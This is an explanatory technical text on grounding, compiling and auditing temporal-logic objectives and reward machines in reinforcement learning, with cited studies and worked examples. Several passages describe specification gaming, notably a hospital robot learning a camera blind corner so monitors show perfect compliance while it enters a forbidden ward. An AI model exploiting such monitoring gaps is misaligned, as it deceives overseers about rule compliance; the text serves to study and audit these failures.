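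In a small simulation, every step from state to reward can be a lookup. Parac and colleagues work through the coffee task, where the agent's state is its square on a grid. When the agent moves left from square (4, 6) to (3, 6), the labelling function returns {coffee}, because the coffee machine is on that square. Three moves later the agent reaches the office, so the trace is {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office} and the reward machine outputs a reward of 1.

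The timing of the lookup also matters. Bacchiani points out that the automaton must use the label of the state the agent arrives in, not the state it has just left. If a programmer uses the earlier state's label, a robot that enters the ward on the last step of an episode never triggers the rule.

### A ward detector with a blind corner

Suppose the cameras miss one corner of the ward, and a short cut to the laboratory crosses it.

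| Step | Where the robot is | Recorded label | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | corridor | {sample} | {sample} |
| 2 | ward, blind corner | {sample} | {sample, ward} |
| 3 | ward, blind corner | {sample} | {sample, ward} |
| 4 | corridor | {sample} | {sample} |
| 5 | laboratory | {sample, lab} | {sample, lab} |

The recorded trace satisfies the corrected formula, F(sample ∧ lab) ∧ G ¬ward, so the robot earns its reward even though the true trace violates the formula. The agent therefore trained on "never be detected in the ward" instead of the designers' rule, "never enter the ward".

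The agent can learn to go through the corner without knowing about the cameras. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 for delivery is worth 0.55 at the start if the agent takes 60 steps around the ward, and 0.64 if it takes 45 steps through the corner, so trial and error favours the corner as it would any other short cut. A reviewer who reads the formula will find nothing wrong, and a monitor that relies on the same cameras will show perfect compliance.

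Testers can also miss the problem if they rely on an accuracy figure. If the corner makes up 2% of the ward's floor and testers place the robot at points spread evenly across it, the detector will catch 98% of them. A detector that missed a random 2% of steps would get the same score, but it would almost certainly detect a robot that spent ten steps in the ward. Testers therefore need to check the places where the trained robot goes, which they may not know until after training.

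The formula also determines which errors are dangerous. Under G ¬ward, the robot gains from crossing the ward only if the detector misses every step of the crossing. Under F lab, a single false `lab` at any point in the run satisfies the formula. An auditor should look for persistent misses in the symbols for forbidden things and isolated false alarms in the symbols for goals.

### Agents that acted on wrong labels

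*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied agents that had to estimate their labels. In one simulated world, the agent drives along a road to collect a package and bring it home. The reward machine gives a reward for each stage and later deducts a penalty if the agent crossed a junction on red. The agent's only camera faces forwards, so it cannot see the traffic light while reversing.

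The simplest method made the agent decide whether each proposition was true or false. The light tends to be red less than half the time, so a reversing agent's best guess was that it had not run a red light. The agent learned to reverse through the junction, including on red. Agents that tracked a probability for each state of the reward machine waited for green.

This is close to the blind corner, but here training used the true reward, including the penalty. The agent used the uncertain labels only to track its progress through the machine. In the hospital example, the faulty labels also determine the reward, which should make the blind corner more attractive to the agent.

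Keeping probabilities caused a different failure in a simulated house, where a cleaning agent starts in the foyer and cannot tell which kitchen chores need doing. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already. One method treated each step's guess as independent evidence, so its probability that a given chore had been done at some point was 1 − (2/3)^t after t steps, or 98% after ten. The agent wandered outside the kitchen until its estimates approached certainty, and never cleaned anything. The same mistake led a mining agent to dig repeatedly in one square with a 30% chance of gold. Each dig raised its estimate that it had found gold, to 51% after the second, although the square's contents never changed. In both cases the reward machine was correct and the error was in the probability estimates.

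Li, Chen and colleagues had the most success with a model that estimates the reward machine's state directly from the agent's whole history. In all four test worlds, an agent using it did about as well as one with perfect labels. The drawback for an auditor is that such a model outputs a state in one task's machine, so there may be no separate `ward` detector to test. Each new task also needs a new model.

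### What a reviewer can inspect

**Simulator flags.** *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly all deep reinforcement learning methods based on formal languages use hand-built labelling functions that draw on the simulator. In such a system, the symbol `ward` may be one comparison of coordinates, which a reviewer can read, run on any state and check against the floor plan. This check shows what the simulated agent was rewarded for. But a real building has no such variable, so the deployed robot needs other detectors to track its progress, and those need their own audit.

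Language models can now write this code too. In the system that Creus Castanver and colleagues built, one model drafts the reward machine and its labelling functions, another criticises the draft, and a person can approve or correct the result. They also had open models of various sizes write both parts for 1,000 grid-world tasks, and another language model judged the results. Larger models were more reliable, but Mistral-Small was better at writing valid automata than correct labelling code. A reviewer who read only its automata would miss the labelling code, where errors were more likely.

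With **hand-set thresholds**, a reviewer can inspect the sensor, the unit and the number, and test cases on either side of it. Choosing the number often involves a decision that someone should have discussed. For example, `ward` might become true when the robot's front edge crosses the doorway, or only when its centre does. In the traffic example, a cut-off of 50% turned "probably not red" into "not red". A cut-off of 10% would have treated a blind crossing as a violation whenever the chance of red was above 10%, but it would also have caused more false alarms. Many reviewers would probably accept those for a safety rule.

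Agents adjust their behaviour to thresholds. In another world built by Li, Chen and colleagues, a robot car had to reach a pillar of a named colour, and the detectors were least certain near the distance that counted as reaching it. The trained agent could avoid this uncertainty by driving closer. A forbidden area gives a robot no such incentive to move away from the threshold, so it may learn to travel right along the area's edge.

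**Learned classifiers and vision-language models.** Reviewers cannot read a `ward` detector out of a network's weights, but they can test it on examples with known answers. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) tests labels from Gemma-4-31B this way. Gemma-4-31B is a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. One test world is a simulated robot arm with a cube, a drawer and a window, and the model answered one yes-or-no question per proposition. The last column below gives the score for answering "no" every time, calculated from how often each proposition was true.

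| Question | Model's accuracy | Always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Is the cube in the drawer? | 99.3% | 83.0% |
| Is the drawer unlocked? | 98.3% | 48.2% |
| Is the window unlocked? | 97.0% | 45.5% |
| Is the drawer open? | 74.6% | 68.1% |
| Is the window fully open? | 59.0% | 63.9% |

Average accuracy was 85.7%, but the window detector's "yes" answers were right only 43% of the time, so always answering "no" would have been more accurate. A stronger model might do better, but confirming that would require testing each proposition.

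The effect on the trained agent depended on the task. When the arm had to close and lock both the drawer and the window, it succeeded 53% of the time with the model's labels and 97% with true ones. When it had to open both, it succeeded 98% of the time with either. Parac and Ardon's method discounts each label using its measured error rates and physical facts, for example that a locked drawer cannot open. Taking the labels at face value cut success on the opening task to 59%. Because the method needs those error rates, a team that uses it will already have some of the evidence an auditor would ask for.

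Even rare errors add up over a run. At an error rate of 2% per step, a given proposition has about a 64% chance of at least one wrong value in 50 steps. In a simple grid world, Parac and Ardon flipped 2% of labels at random. Agents that treated the labels as correct then succeeded 55% of the time on a task with ordering rules, compared with 99% with the original labels, and 70% of the time on a task with a safety rule, compared with 95%.

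With a vision-language model, a reviewer can also read the question the model is given. Parac and Ardon's scene description told their model that a cube which is not visible is inside the drawer. That was presumably true of their recordings. But if an agent could push the cube out of the camera's view, a model that followed the rule would report success. A reviewer could notice this problem by reading the wording, but not from the score of 99.3%. The robot-arm agents had little opportunity to discover such a trick because they learned from a fixed set of recordings. An agent that learns by acting would have more.

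### Symbols that pass every test with the wrong meaning

In all these cases, someone told the software what each symbol meant, through code, examples or a question. Labelling thousands of images for every symbol is expensive, so designers sometimes record only whether each run was good and train the detectors until the formula's results match those verdicts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews a failure of this approach called a reasoning shortcut, in which the verdicts are right but the symbols have unintended meanings.

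Their example is a car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", trained only on whether it should have stopped. Its `red_light` detector may learn to respond to pedestrians as well, while its `pedestrian` detector never activates. Every decision is still correct, because either symbol makes the car stop. Then engineers add an exception that lets the car proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. Because the `pedestrian` detector never activates, the car drives on in an emergency even when people are in the road.

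*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) formally defines a shortcut as a set of learned concepts that fits the training data as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) attributes shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. If the rules treat two symbols alike, the detectors can swap them and still satisfy every rule.

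The simplest shortcut doesn't require a swap. A model can satisfy "if P then Q" by never reporting P, as *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) explains. Suppose the hospital trained its `ward` detector on approved runs and required G ¬ward to be true of all of them. A detector that always answered "no" would meet that requirement on every run.

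Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, extend the idea to temporal formulas and automata. They count the mappings of the symbols that leave a specification's verdict unchanged on every possible run, which no amount of data could rule out. In their example, an agent must visit a pickaxe, some lava and a door in any order, on a grid that also contains a gem and empty squares. There are 5^5 = 3,125 ways to map the five symbols to one another. The three targets can be swapped in six ways, and the gem and the empty square can each take either of the two irrelevant meanings, which gives four combinations. So 6 × 4 = 24 mappings always produce the same verdict, and only one of them is correct.

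In the tests, tasks made up only of places to visit averaged 27.3 mappings, and tasks that also had things to avoid averaged 6. These counts are minimums, because real training data covers only some of the possible runs and so rules out fewer wrong mappings. The algorithm takes less than a second per formula, so an auditor could run it before anyone builds a detector.

A shortcut of this kind may not harm the current task. If the hospital's rules forbid both the ward and the pharmacy, swapping their detectors leaves the reward the same on every run. But if a manager later deletes the pharmacy rule so that the robot can go in, the robot will avoid the pharmacy and drive through the ward. Formal proofs have the same weakness. A proof that a car always stops for `pedestrian` is of little use if the symbol means something else.

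Marconato and colleagues stress that accuracy on the verdicts cannot reveal the fault, and that people tend to assume a symbol's meaning matches its name. An auditor therefore needs examples in which someone has labeled the symbol itself, and should ask how each detector was trained before trusting any figure about the whole formula.

### Does the grounding code hide the objective?

Critics of logical objectives could argue that the formula is only a summary of the real objective. F(sample ∧ lab) ∧ G ¬ward fits on one line, but its symbols depend on camera software, cut-offs and perhaps a network with billions of weights. Li, Klassen and colleagues, who present formal language as a way to reduce reward hacking, accept part of this criticism and write that "ambiguity in the propositions themselves remains a concern".

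The critics are right that errors can hide in the detectors, but reward code relies on the same detectors, so rewriting the formula as code would not remove the blind corner. The code arguably needs more from the sensors, since its progress bonus uses the robot's exact position at every step. Grounding is therefore no reason to prefer code to logic. The problem is worse in a learned reward model, because a single network does both detection and judgement.

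Supporters of logic can also point out that it divides the work of auditing. Nurses and managers can decide whether the robot may ever cross the ward, and an engineer with a floor plan can check whether `ward` is true when it should be. In the *RM-VLM* experiments, a language model wrote reward machines equivalent to the experts' in 114 of 120 attempts, and in all 120 when given the experts' propositions. The rules were therefore mostly sound, and the label tests showed that the weakness lay in two of the five symbols. A poor success rate on the whole task would not have shown which part to repair. Parac and Ardon also reused the same labelled recordings for all the tasks in each world, so one set of tests can serve many formulas.

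Separate symbols may also be easier to learn. Li, Klassen and colleagues used the same recordings to train one detector per proposition and a network that predicted the reward for whole tasks. In a simulated robot world, agents trained on the whole-task network scored highly on that network but earned almost nothing under the true labels. Agents trained on the separate detectors learned to lift boxes in orders that no recording contained. The whole-task network was at a disadvantage because the recordings included few successful runs of the complete tasks. That is common in practice, though, since it is easier to collect examples of a robot in a ward than examples of a complicated job done well.

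A programmer can divide reward code the same way, by writing `in_ward` as a function and testing it alone. But an LTL formula can't contain a raw measurement, so its author has to name every fact it uses, while a programmer can leave the comparison unnamed inside a longer expression. This gives logic a modest advantage, though a coding standard could provide much of the same benefit.

The division also depends on a written definition of each symbol. The corrected formula, F(sample ∧ lab), assumes that `sample` means "a tube is in the tray now". In one of Parac and Ardon's test worlds, the propositions are events, true only on the step when the agent picks something up. If the hospital's engineers defined `sample` that way, the corrected formula could be satisfied only if the robot picked up the tube inside the laboratory, and the original F(sample ∧ F lab) would be the sensible choice. If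 `sample` meant "a tube has been collected at some point", the corrected formula would again reward an empty tray. Nobody can judge whether the rule is right without knowing which definition the detector implements.

An engineer also can't judge whether a detector is accurate enough without knowing the rule that uses it. A `lab` detector with one false alarm in 1,000 steps might be fine for a rule that keeps the robot out of the laboratory overnight, where a false alarm causes only an occasional unnecessary stop. Under `F lab`, which requires the robot to reach the laboratory eventually, the same false alarm could reward a robot that never arrives.

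The division no longer helps an auditor when a single label carries all the meaning. A designer could write F task_done_properly, which anyone can read and which meets every usual standard for a short, clear specification. The detector would then have to define what counts as doing the task properly, and auditing it would be no easier than auditing reward code or a learned reward model. Parac and Ardon tested something very close to this. One of their comparison methods used the vision-language model to judge whether the whole task was complete and gave a reward if the output was yes. On the four robot-arm tasks, agents trained this way succeeded 73%, 9%, 2% and 0% of the time. With separate propositions and a reward machine, the figures were 98%, 53%, 87% and 73%. Some of the gap probably comes from the reward machine's extra rewards for partial progress, which make learning easier.

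Most real propositions fall somewhere between `ward` and `task_done_properly`. `handled_safely`, `patient_comfortable` and `warm_greeting` look like facts but contain judgements that the stakeholders should have had a chance to dispute. An auditor can check by asking two people who don't know what the robot is for to label the same clips. Given a floor plan, they should nearly always agree on `ward`. If they can't label a proposition without asking what the hospital wants, the label contains part of the objective, and the auditor has to examine it as closely as the formula.

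## From the formula to the reward the agent receives

Even with perfect detectors, a formula only separates runs that satisfy it from runs that don't. The robot learns from rewards, so software has to convert the formula into rewards. That conversion involves choices that don't appear in the formula, and some of them change which behaviour earns the most reward.

### Automaton, paired states and payment

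Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, describe four steps that most systems follow. For the corrected hospital formula, F(sample ∧ lab) ∧ G ¬ward, they look like this:

1. A program translates the formula into an automaton that records which parts of the formula are still outstanding. It starts in *waiting*, moves to *delivered* when `sample` and `lab` are true together, and moves to *violated* for good at any step where `ward` is true.
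2. As with a reward machine, the system tracks the automaton's state beside the environment's state. If the robot can be in 1,000 situations, there are now up to 3,000 pairs.
3. The system attaches rewards to moves between pairs, for instance 1 for reaching *delivered* and 0 for everything else.
4. A standard algorithm such as Q-learning, which estimates from experience how much reward each action leads to, learns a policy over the pairs.

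Bacchiani gets the same information by rewriting the formula after every step. Once the robot delivers, the first half drops out and G ¬ward remains. If the robot then enters the ward, this remaining formula becomes false. The reward depends on the formula left when the episode ends, so a robot that delivers and then crosses the ward gets nothing. Under step 3, as with the earlier reward machine, it would keep its reward, and both approaches are plausible translations of the same formula.

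### How a discount can reverse the ranking

Suppose the robot earns 1 on delivery, which ends the episode, and has two routes. One takes 10 steps, but on one run in ten a crowded corridor forces the robot into the ward, which ends the run with no reward. The other takes 30 steps and always succeeds. Discounted learning assigns a value of γ^k to a run that first reaches its target at step k (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*).

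| Discount per step | 10-step route | 30-step route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.995 | 0.856 | 0.860 |
| 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent learns the 10-step route and enters the ward on a tenth of its runs. The formula ranks the routes in the opposite order because it does not depend on speed.

The two routes break even at a discount of about 0.9947, but that figure depends on how often the robot makes decisions. If engineers make the controller act ten times as often, the same routes take 100 and 300 steps, and the break-even point rises to about 0.9995. A discount of 0.995, which correctly favored the safe route before, now favors the shorter one. If training stops each episode after 25 steps, the safe route earns nothing at any discount.

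*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves, under a technical assumption, that for tasks with a fixed maximum length, a discount close enough to 1 gives the same best policy as no discount. But designers can't simply pick a very high discount. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) points out that most algorithms for discounted reward become less stable as the discount approaches 1, and that how close it must be depends on features of the environment that the designer usually doesn't know.

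### When a translation preserves the best policies

Alur and colleagues proved that no reward avoids the problem at every discount, even for a formula as simple as F lab. Suppose the robot can take a lift that reaches the laboratory at once 95% of the time and otherwise traps it for good. It can also wait at a door that opens with a small probability at each step. Waiting is the better choice under F lab, because the door is certain to open eventually. But if the door opens on 1% of steps and the discount is 0.99, waiting is worth about 0.50 and the lift 0.94. A discount of 0.9999 makes waiting worth more than the lift, but if the door opens on only one step in a million, waiting is worth just 0.01 even at that discount.

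The proof generalises this idea. A designer has to choose the reward and the discount without knowing the environment's transition probabilities, which are the chances of each next state after each action. For any choice, some transition probabilities make the agent prefer a policy that is worse by the formula. The result covers any reward based on the run's history, and Alur and colleagues note that the proof extends to safety rules such as G ¬ward. The discounted reward may still be the better objective in some cases. Few hospitals would want a robot to wait a million steps at a door, so in that case the formula may need changing instead.

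Scoring the agent by its long-run average reward per step removes the discount, and Alur and colleagues show that this works for reaching a goal and for avoiding a hazard. It fails for G F charger ("keep returning to the charger forever") if the reward machine reads only labels. With a reward of 1 for each step on the charger, a robot that returns every ten steps without fail averages 0.1, while one that has a 50% chance of never reaching the charger, but stays there if it does, averages 0.5 in expectation.

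The choice of compiler, the program that turns formulas into rewards, therefore matters. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in an earlier published translation. In their example, an agent on a two-by-two grid must settle in either of two acceptable squares and never enter a forbidden one. It can always succeed by moving once and then staying put. The earlier translation rewarded only one acceptable square at a time, so an agent that landed on the other would leave it and risk entering the forbidden square. If each move is equally likely to go along the row or the column, the agent succeeds only two-thirds of the time.

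Hahn and colleagues proposed a different translation. Each time the automaton makes an accepting move, meaning one that a successful run must repeat for ever, the run ends with a small probability 1 − ζ and the agent wins. Runs that keep making accepting moves are sure to win in the end. Runs that make only a few can win by luck, but this becomes rarer as ζ approaches 1. They proved that above some threshold for ζ, any policy that is best for this reward is also best for the formula. It is enough that

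(1 − ζ) × f < δ,

where f is the largest number of accepting moves that any policy is expected to make before it settles into its long-run pattern, and δ is the difference in success probability between the best policy and the next best. If f is 20 and δ is 0.02, ζ must be above 0.999.

Both f and δ depend on the unknown transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues report that practitioners therefore set ζ to a large default value and hope it is enough. If some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, any ζ works in theory, but training can still go wrong. In one of Hahn and colleagues' tests, Q-learning with low values of ζ gave equal ratings after 20,000 episodes to a strategy that always satisfied the formula and one that never did, and the resulting mixture of the two succeeded half the time.

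Later guarantees have similar conditions. Shao proves, under an assumption common in this literature, that a suitable reward limit and discount exist, but calls guarantees for continuous states and actions an open problem. This open problem applies to a real hospital robot, which moves through continuous space.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that no algorithm, with or without a reward, can guarantee a nearly best policy with high probability after a number of trials fixed in advance, unless the formula can be decided within a fixed number of steps. In their example, one action sometimes leads to the goal and another sometimes leads to a trap, but usually nothing happens. If something happens once in 10,000 tries, an agent that tries 1,000 times has less than a 10% chance of seeing it happen, and otherwise has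 to guess. "Stay out of the ward for 600 steps" can therefore have such a guarantee, but G ¬ward over an endless run cannot. An episode limit makes the problem learnable by replacing the endless objective with a finite one.

Researchers have since found ways around these results, each at a cost:

- *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) gives a guarantee after finitely many trials, but the number depends on how long the environment takes to show its long-run behaviour.
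- *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) answers a question that Alur and colleagues left open. A translation to average reward can preserve the best policies for every LTL formula if the reward machine has memory and reads the environment's states and actions as well as the labels. Agents can then learn the best policy in the limit, with no date by which they will have done so.
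- Kazemi and colleagues translate formulas to average reward for agents that never restart, but only formulas that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate. This excludes G ¬ward, which one step can break.
- Palasamudram and colleagues avoid rewards altogether. Their algorithm estimates the environment's transition probabilities in stages, with stricter tolerances each time, and from some stage onwards produces only best policies. The stage depends on quantities that the user doesn't know.

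A claim that training "provably maximises satisfaction" may thus be true and still say little about the policy in front of a reviewer.

### Graded scores, shaping and weights

Rewards that arrive only on success are hard to learn from, because an untrained agent rarely succeeds. In two of Bacchiani's grid tasks, agents rewarded only for satisfying the formula never learned a policy that satisfied it in 39 training runs, some as long as two million episodes. With extra reward for getting closer to satisfying the formula, all 39 runs succeeded. Designers therefore have good reason to add to the reward, and a reviewer has to check what they added.

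With STL, the reward is often the robustness score. Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, treat maximising expected robustness and maximising the probability of satisfaction as two separate problems. For example, if the robot must stay at least 2 metres from the ward, a policy whose closest approach is always 2.1 metres scores 0.1 and never breaks the rule. A policy whose closest approach is 3 metres on 80% of runs and 1 metre on the rest has a higher average score, 0.6, but breaks the rule on 20% of runs.

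The policy with the highest robustness sometimes also has the highest chance of satisfying the formula, and *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (2015) analyses one such case. But in an airspeed control test, *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) found controllers with similar average robustness but different satisfaction rates, so a reviewer should ask for both measures.

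The reward also depends on the choice of units, because the score for "A and B" is the lower of the scores for A and B. Suppose the robot must stay 2 metres from the ward and keep the tube below 8 °C, and on some run it has half a metre and 3 degrees to spare. If distance is measured in metres, the scores are 0.5 and 3, so distance sets the reward. In centimetres, the distance score is 50, so temperature sets the reward. The formula is true in either case, but the agent is working on a different problem. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016) warns that such differences in scale may lead an agent to put all its effort into one sub-task.

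Some researchers replace the minimum with smoother functions that are easier to learn from. *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes a smooth function that gives credit for improving any part of the formula. This function is not sound, so the sign of the score no longer reliably shows whether the run satisfied the formula. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) describes robustness scores in general as a form of reward shaping.

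For automata, the shaping reward is usually based on the distance to an accepting state. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute it automatically from the reward machine, and *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives* (2022) estimates the shortest route to acceptance. Both use the safe form of shaping described earlier, which rewards changes in a function φ of the state. Bacchiani shows that this works without a discount because the shaping rewards along a run add up to φ at the end minus φ at the start. Every policy starts from the same distribution of states, and in Bacchiani's scheme φ has one final value for success and a lower one for failure, so the expected total rises with the probability of satisfying the formula.

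Other forms of shaping lack this guarantee. According to *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (2021), Ng and colleagues also showed in 1999 that for any such shaping reward, there is some environment and original reward for which adding it makes every previously optimal policy suboptimal.

The reward can also change during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews a method that revises an LTL-based reward after a block of episodes if the agent succeeds too rarely. The method's guarantee covers the constructed reward but not a separately specified task reward. In *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020), the formula is only advice to speed up learning, and the best policy may violate it. A reviewer who sees G ¬ward in such a system's files could easily mistake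 it for a requirement.

Many systems also combine the formula with a task reward, for example for saving energy. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, maximise the task reward plus λ times a score for satisfying the formula. They prove that the formula takes priority if λ is greater than

(R_max − R_min) / (ε(1 − γ)),

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest task rewards per step, and ε is a lower bound on the gap in formula score between the best policies and all others. If the task reward ranges from 0 to 1, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.05, λ must exceed 2,000. Since ε is rarely known, they tune λ by experiment. They also report that agents trained on such mixtures often ignore the formula entirely, because the task reward arrives early and the formula's reward rarely arrives at all. Kazemi and colleagues avoid the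 weight by ranking the goals, so that the task reward only decides between policies that are equally good by the formula.

Weights on the parts of a formula cause a similar problem. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) shows that maximising a weighted sum of goals differs from maximising the chance of meeting them all. Suppose delivery has weight 0.7 and staying out of the ward has weight 0.3. A robot that always delivers through the ward scores 0.7. A second robot that never enters the ward but delivers on only 40% of runs scores 0.58, although only the second robot ever satisfies the whole formula.

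### Why a satisfied formula may not explain the behaviour

The robot tested behind closed ward doors satisfied a clause that its tests never exercised. Bacchiani illustrates the same problem with a small grid on which an agent must reach a goal, avoid holes and, if it steps on a square called `act`, later visit one called `reset`:

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset)

Two eight-move paths satisfy the formula. One steps on `act` and then visits `reset`. The other never steps on `act`, so it satisfies the last clause only because the clause's condition never arises, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. Both paths have the same success rate and total reward, but only the first is evidence that the agent will reset when it needs to.

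Bacchiani's audit checks whether each successful run relied on `reset` by treating `reset` as never true, which turns the clause into "never step on `act`". A run that still satisfies the changed formula did not rely on `reset`. The audit then calculates how often successful runs could have relied on it, to distinguish a gap in the agent's behaviour from a feature of the map. In a taxi task, for example, every trained agent avoided the situation that would have required a maintenance visit, so the tests never exercised the maintenance rule.

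The form of the reward influenced which kind of path the grid agents learned. Bacchiani trained 50 agents with each reward. Among agents rewarded only for satisfying the formula, the share of successful runs that did not rely on `reset` averaged 24 percentage points higher than among comparable agents. Among agents trained with shaping, it was about 17 points lower. The shaped reward has the same best policies as the unshaped one, so shaping changed which of several equally good policies the agents reached. This finding comes from one small grid, though it held up under a second learning algorithm and different reward sizes.

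A reviewer might delete a clause and retrain the agent to see whether the clause mattered. Bacchiani proves that this test can fail. A policy that satisfies the full formula with certainty also satisfies any weaker version with certainty, so it earns the maximum under both. Suppose the hospital removes G ¬ward and retrains the robot. If the new robot still avoids the ward, the clause may or may not have influenced the first one, and if it now crosses the ward, the learner may just have picked a different policy among several tied for best. The proof assumes no discount; with one, a shortcut through the ward would earn more once the rule was gone, and retraining would be more informative.

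Bacchiani checked how widely the deletion test could work on 173 published specifications, 149 from a project called DeepLTL and 24 from work on reward machines. They contain 4,526 places where part of a formula could be weakened. The audit flagged 3,482 of them for a collision, meaning that weakening one part gives the same result as weakening another, so nobody could tell which part was responsible for a change. It flagged 1,297 as parts that the whole formula requires, and some places had both problems. Only 631 (14%) passed this screening, and none in the DeepLTL files passed every check. Bacchiani trained no agents on these specifications, so these counts show how often the test would be invalid but don't measure how often clauses are idle.

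A better experiment trains agents on two incompatible goals. Bacchiani rewarded one group for visiting `act` and another for avoiding it, and all 50 agents in each group learned what their reward required. Reviewers can also create the condition in tests, for instance by opening the ward doors. The exact calculations need environments small enough to enumerate, so a real hospital robot would need estimates from sampled runs.

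### What a reviewer needs beside the formula

In the hospital's reward code, the progress bonus and the size of each payment are in plain view. In a logical system the equivalent choices usually sit in a training configuration or a software library. A reviewer should ask for five things before treating the formula as the objective:

| Item | What to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | Its value, and the number of control steps in the slowest acceptable run | The discount raised to that number of steps is far below 1 |
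| Episode length | The limit in training, and how long the robot will run in use | The limit is shorter than the slowest acceptable run, or the formula describes endless behaviour |
| Shaping terms | The exact expression, and a record of any changes during training | The extra reward is not a change in one fixed function of the state |
| Weights | Every weight, and the units of each measured quantity | An agent can earn more from the task reward than from satisfying the formula |
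| Compiler | Its version, the automaton it produced, and the theorem it relies on | The theorem doesn't cover this type of formula, or its threshold was a default value |

The reviewer can then choose a few policies that the formula clearly ranks, such as the 10-step and 30-step routes, and calculate the reward each would earn under the actual settings. If the rewards rank the policies differently, the agent has an incentive to do something other than what the formula describes. This check needs only arithmetic and estimates of each policy's length and success rate, but it covers only the policies the reviewer thinks to compare.

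## How reward code is audited, and what audits have found

A reviewer can give the reward program any run, including one that no agent has ever produced, and add up the rewards. Researchers have also used this method to find many of the faults in reward code.

### An audit of driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that trained driving agents with reinforcement learning. They included every paper they found at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from specialist driving venues. They chose ten for close study, wrote to the authors for missing details, and then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

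| Check | What the auditor asks | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of driving as well as for outcomes? | 13 of 19 did, and 2 more arguably did |
| Preference order | Does a run that people think is worse earn more? | Yes in 7 of the 9 that allowed the calculation |
| Risk | How often could the car crash before staying parked earned more? | In all 9, more often than a drunk teenager |
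| Loopholes | Do trained agents repeat some bad behaviour that earns reward? | One mild case |
| Missing outcomes | Does the reward leave out something people care about? | No count |
| Double counting | Do two terms measure the same outcome? | No count |
| Trial and error | Did the designers tune the reward until the agent did well? | Yes for all 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | Does the paper leave out the reward, the discount, the conditions that end an episode or the length of a step? | 9 of 10 did |

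The reviewers could do some of these checks by reading alone. They recognised shaping in rewards for staying near the centre of the lane and in penalties for changing lanes. Such terms describe a style of driving and can do harm. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Eight of the ten papers that the reviewers studied closely used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the objective or discussed whether it left the best policy unchanged, and only two acknowledged using it. Classifying a term as shaping involves judgement, because few driving papers state a "true" objective to compare the reward with.

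The reviewers found other faults only by doing some arithmetic. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would choose the parked car, but the reward functions in seven of the nine papers gave the crash a higher total. One likely reason is that the car collects a reward for progress along the first half of the route, and a single collision penalty is too small to cancel it. Someone reading the code could find both terms without noticing which is larger over a whole journey.

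A reward proportional to the share of the route covered can mislead in a subtler way, because a taxi that always stops halfway earns the same on average as one that completes half its trips and declines the rest. Knox and colleagues strongly prefer the second taxi, and most passengers probably would too.

The reviewers could do these calculations only because the authors answered their letters. An auditor with only the published reward terms would not have known how long a step lasted or when an episode ended.

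Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes, perhaps because the designers had already tuned them away. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward until the agent behaved acceptably. Such tuning removes only the faults that show up in the designers' own tests.

### How many crashes a reward permits

The crash comparison shows only whether crashing earns less than parking, and a reward that passes it may still make crashes far too cheap. To measure this, Knox and colleagues compare a certain outcome with a gamble. Suppose a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0, and a crash earns −50. If a car that sets off succeeds with probability p, its expected return is

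10p − 50(1 − p).

This equals 0, the return for staying parked, when p is 5/6. That value of p is the indifference point, where the two options are equally good. An agent that maximises this reward will therefore set off as long as it expects to crash on fewer than one trip in six.

Distance per crash is easier to compare with human driving. At the indifference point, the car completes five trips for every crash and covers another half trip before it crashes. If each trip is 10 km, it drives 5.5 trips, or 55 km, per collision.

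With a reward of +10 per trip, the crash penalty would have to be about −100,000 for the indifference point to reach one collision per 100,000 km, so a penalty of −50 is much less strict than it looks.

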